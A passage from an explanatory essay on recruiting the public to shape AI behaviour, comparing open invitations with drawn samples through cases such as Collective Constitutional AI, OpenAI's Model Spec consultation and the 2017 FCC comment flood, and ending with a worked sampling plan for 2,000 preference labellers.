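Exercises that ask the public how AI should behave face the same decisions, although many of them produce rules instead of preference labels. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to train a model on principles written by members of the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The survey company PureSpectrum helped them recruit 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not let them match on race.

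They also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this screen had produced poor data. The screen changed the target population and may have excluded a large part of the country, since only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

The participants' views reached the model in these steps:

1. Participants voted on one another's statements about how an AI should behave. They had to vote on 30 before adding their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense.
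2. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements under criteria they had set beforehand, leaving 275.
3. A program sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.
4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing principles.
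5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained an experimental model to follow them.

The scoring rule offers some protection against an influx. If 90% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With groups of equal size, 70% of all participants agree. If newcomers who vote like the first group expand it to 90% of participants, overall agreement rises to 86%, but the score is still 0.45. The cut-off was about 0.72, which a statement reaches if 85% of each group agrees. The protection fails if newcomers vote so differently that the program divides participants into different groups.

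The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles in all nine social categories tested, and did about equally well in mathematics and language.

In 2025, OpenAI sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges introduced selection bias. OpenAI does not specify in that account which channel it used to recruit them.

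Each participant ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the choices. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood their views correctly. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in such exercises.

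Community Alignment collected labels that developers can use directly. Meta hired the annotators through a labelling platform, and they supplied 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The project also showed that careful recruitment has a limit, because participants can't pick an answer they aren't shown. Before building the dataset, the researchers had YouGov recruit 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, and found that they differed widely in the values they preferred in answers. But when an AI model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that favoured traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with different values raised this to 60%.

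Of the exercises published in 2026, Anthropic's interviews were used least directly to shape a model. The company writes that they inform how it builds Claude, but it did not turn them into a list of principles. In November 2025 six companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in asking the public about AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a sample of 503 people in India and the United States, chosen to be representative. The exercise produced a report. The Collective Intelligence Project runs recurring international consultations called Global Dialogues, which influence testing more than training. Its *Democracy and AI* lists Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes among the organisations that have used the results, partly to decide what to evaluate.

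### Open invitation or drawn sample

Anyone who hears about an exercise can join if the invitation is open, but only people the organiser has picked can join a drawn sample. Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy, use drawn samples. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the organiser writes to between 10,000 and 30,000 randomly chosen people and a lottery then selects the members from those who accept.

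Publicity can also affect a drawn sample, because people still decide whether to accept, but it does so much less. Suppose 5% of those invited normally accept, but a tenth of them have seen a video that doubles viewers' acceptance rate to 10%. Viewers then make up 18% of those who accept, whereas on an open site they could easily be the majority.

This protection takes a lot of work. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) uses a German assembly on nutrition as its example. The organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters and give every resident an equal chance of an invitation. But they had to approach each municipality separately for its address register, so they wanted to involve no more than 80 municipalities. Postal lists, which some organisers use instead, under-represent rural areas and households that don't speak English, among other groups. Anthropic, by contrast, reached 80,508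 of its own users in a week.

#### The net-neutrality consultation

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. On 7 May the comedian John Oliver urged viewers of his television show to object, and so many people tried to comment that the agency's site became extremely slow. The FCC blamed a cyberattack, but its inspector general later found no evidence of one and attributed the surge to the show.

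Oliver's viewers were real people, but nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, according to Arbel's (2021) Associated Press report on an investigation by New York's attorney general. The Daily Beast reports that about 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by broadband companies, which favoured repeal. A 19-year-old student used software and invented identities to submit another 7.7 million opposing repeal. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* adds that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew their contractors were committing fraud.

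That leaves more than four million comments that the investigation did not class as fake. Better identity checks could have kept out many of the fabricated comments but would not have made the genuine ones representative. Officials could still have learned from the genuine comments' arguments, but they would have been wrong to treat the number of comments on each side as a measure of what Americans wanted.

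#### The case for each method

The best argument for open participation is that a drawn sample can miss the people who know most about a problem. If one person in 1,000 relies on a screen reader, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) also argues that people need a way to report problems once a system is in use, just as citizens can object to what a government does between elections.

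Drawn samples sometimes do better than this suggests. The 1,002 Americans in the 2023 exercise produced a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's own list lacked. But a general principle can't replace a report that a particular button doesn't work with a screen reader.

People also self-select into recruited samples. Dai (2026) notes in *Who is the public?* that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part. She still considers polls useful for broad judgements, such as the contrast between AI experts and Claude users, who were generally positive about AI, and a representative sample of Americans, who were generally negative. An open invitation that spread mainly among enthusiasts would have missed the second group.

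The organiser of a drawn sample has a lot of power, because they decide which population counts and which traits to match. An open invitation doesn't remove that power. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that it also matters at which stages people take part, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. OpenAI selected the prompts for which its participants ranked answers, and its staff decided which changes to adopt. The company would have kept control of both decisions even if it had opened the exercise to everyone.

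*AI and Democratic Publics* objects to the emphasis on deliberation and random selection, and argues that scholars should study lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This is a reasonable criticism of one-off panels as a form of democracy, but a weaker objection to using a panel to estimate how many people prefer one answer to another.

A drawn sample is clearly better for that narrower purpose, while an open channel is better for discovering problems the organiser hadn't thought of. An organiser can run both, as long as the open channel's votes are kept out of the estimate. *From Clicks to Consensus* reports that a German citizens' assembly on disinformation did something similar in 2024, when its members worked with contributions from thousands of people online.

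### A plan for 2,000 participants

Suppose a company wants preference labels that represent the adults in one country who used its chatbot in the past month. Its records show that 30% of these users are under 30, 40% are aged 30 to 49 and 30% are 50 or older, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group.

**Quotas.** On the first day, the company saves a list of eligible users. It fills 1,800 places from this list and reserves 200 for people who join later.

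| Age | Women | Men | Places reserved for later joiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| 30–49 | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| 50 and over | 300 | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

The totals include the last column, and half of that column's places in each row are for women. If one invitation in ten succeeds, the company needs to invite 18,000 people from the saved list. It sends 2,250 invitations a week for eight weeks, and admits 25 later joiners a week by lottery.

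Suppose a video brings in 100,000 new users who choose longer answers 20 percentage points more often than everyone else. If they can fill at most a tenth of the places, they can raise the overall share of longer answers chosen by no more than two points. With open sign-up, they might supply three quarters of the labels and raise it by 15. The company can also use the 200 reserved places to measure how the newcomers differ, to within about seven points on a question everyone answers.

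Each person judges 20 pairs and no more, including two frozen reference items that everyone sees. This gives 40,000 labels. At two minutes a pair and $28 an hour, pay comes to about $37,000. Each label is stored with the participant's code, join date and answer to the question "How did you hear about this project?"

**Pausing.** The company stops sending invitations if any of the following happens:

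- The acceptance rate in any of the six groups reaches twice its average for the first two weeks.
- More than 15% of a week's participants heard about the project from a video, a news story or social media.
- Support for one answer to a reference item is at least ten points away from its average for the first two weeks.

With 250 people a week, the reference items have about an 11% chance of causing a needless pause at some point in the last six weeks. In any one week, they have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real shift of 7.5 points, so the plan relies mainly on the quotas to limit smaller changes.

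During a pause, people who have already started may finish, and the company marks all labels from that week for separate analysis. It has two weeks to find the cause. If the cause is publicity, the company resumes with the saved list and admits no more later joiners.

Collection ends when 2,000 people have finished or after twelve weeks, counting any pauses. The company weights the data to correct for unfilled places. Nobody compares the models' results until all the labels have been collected.
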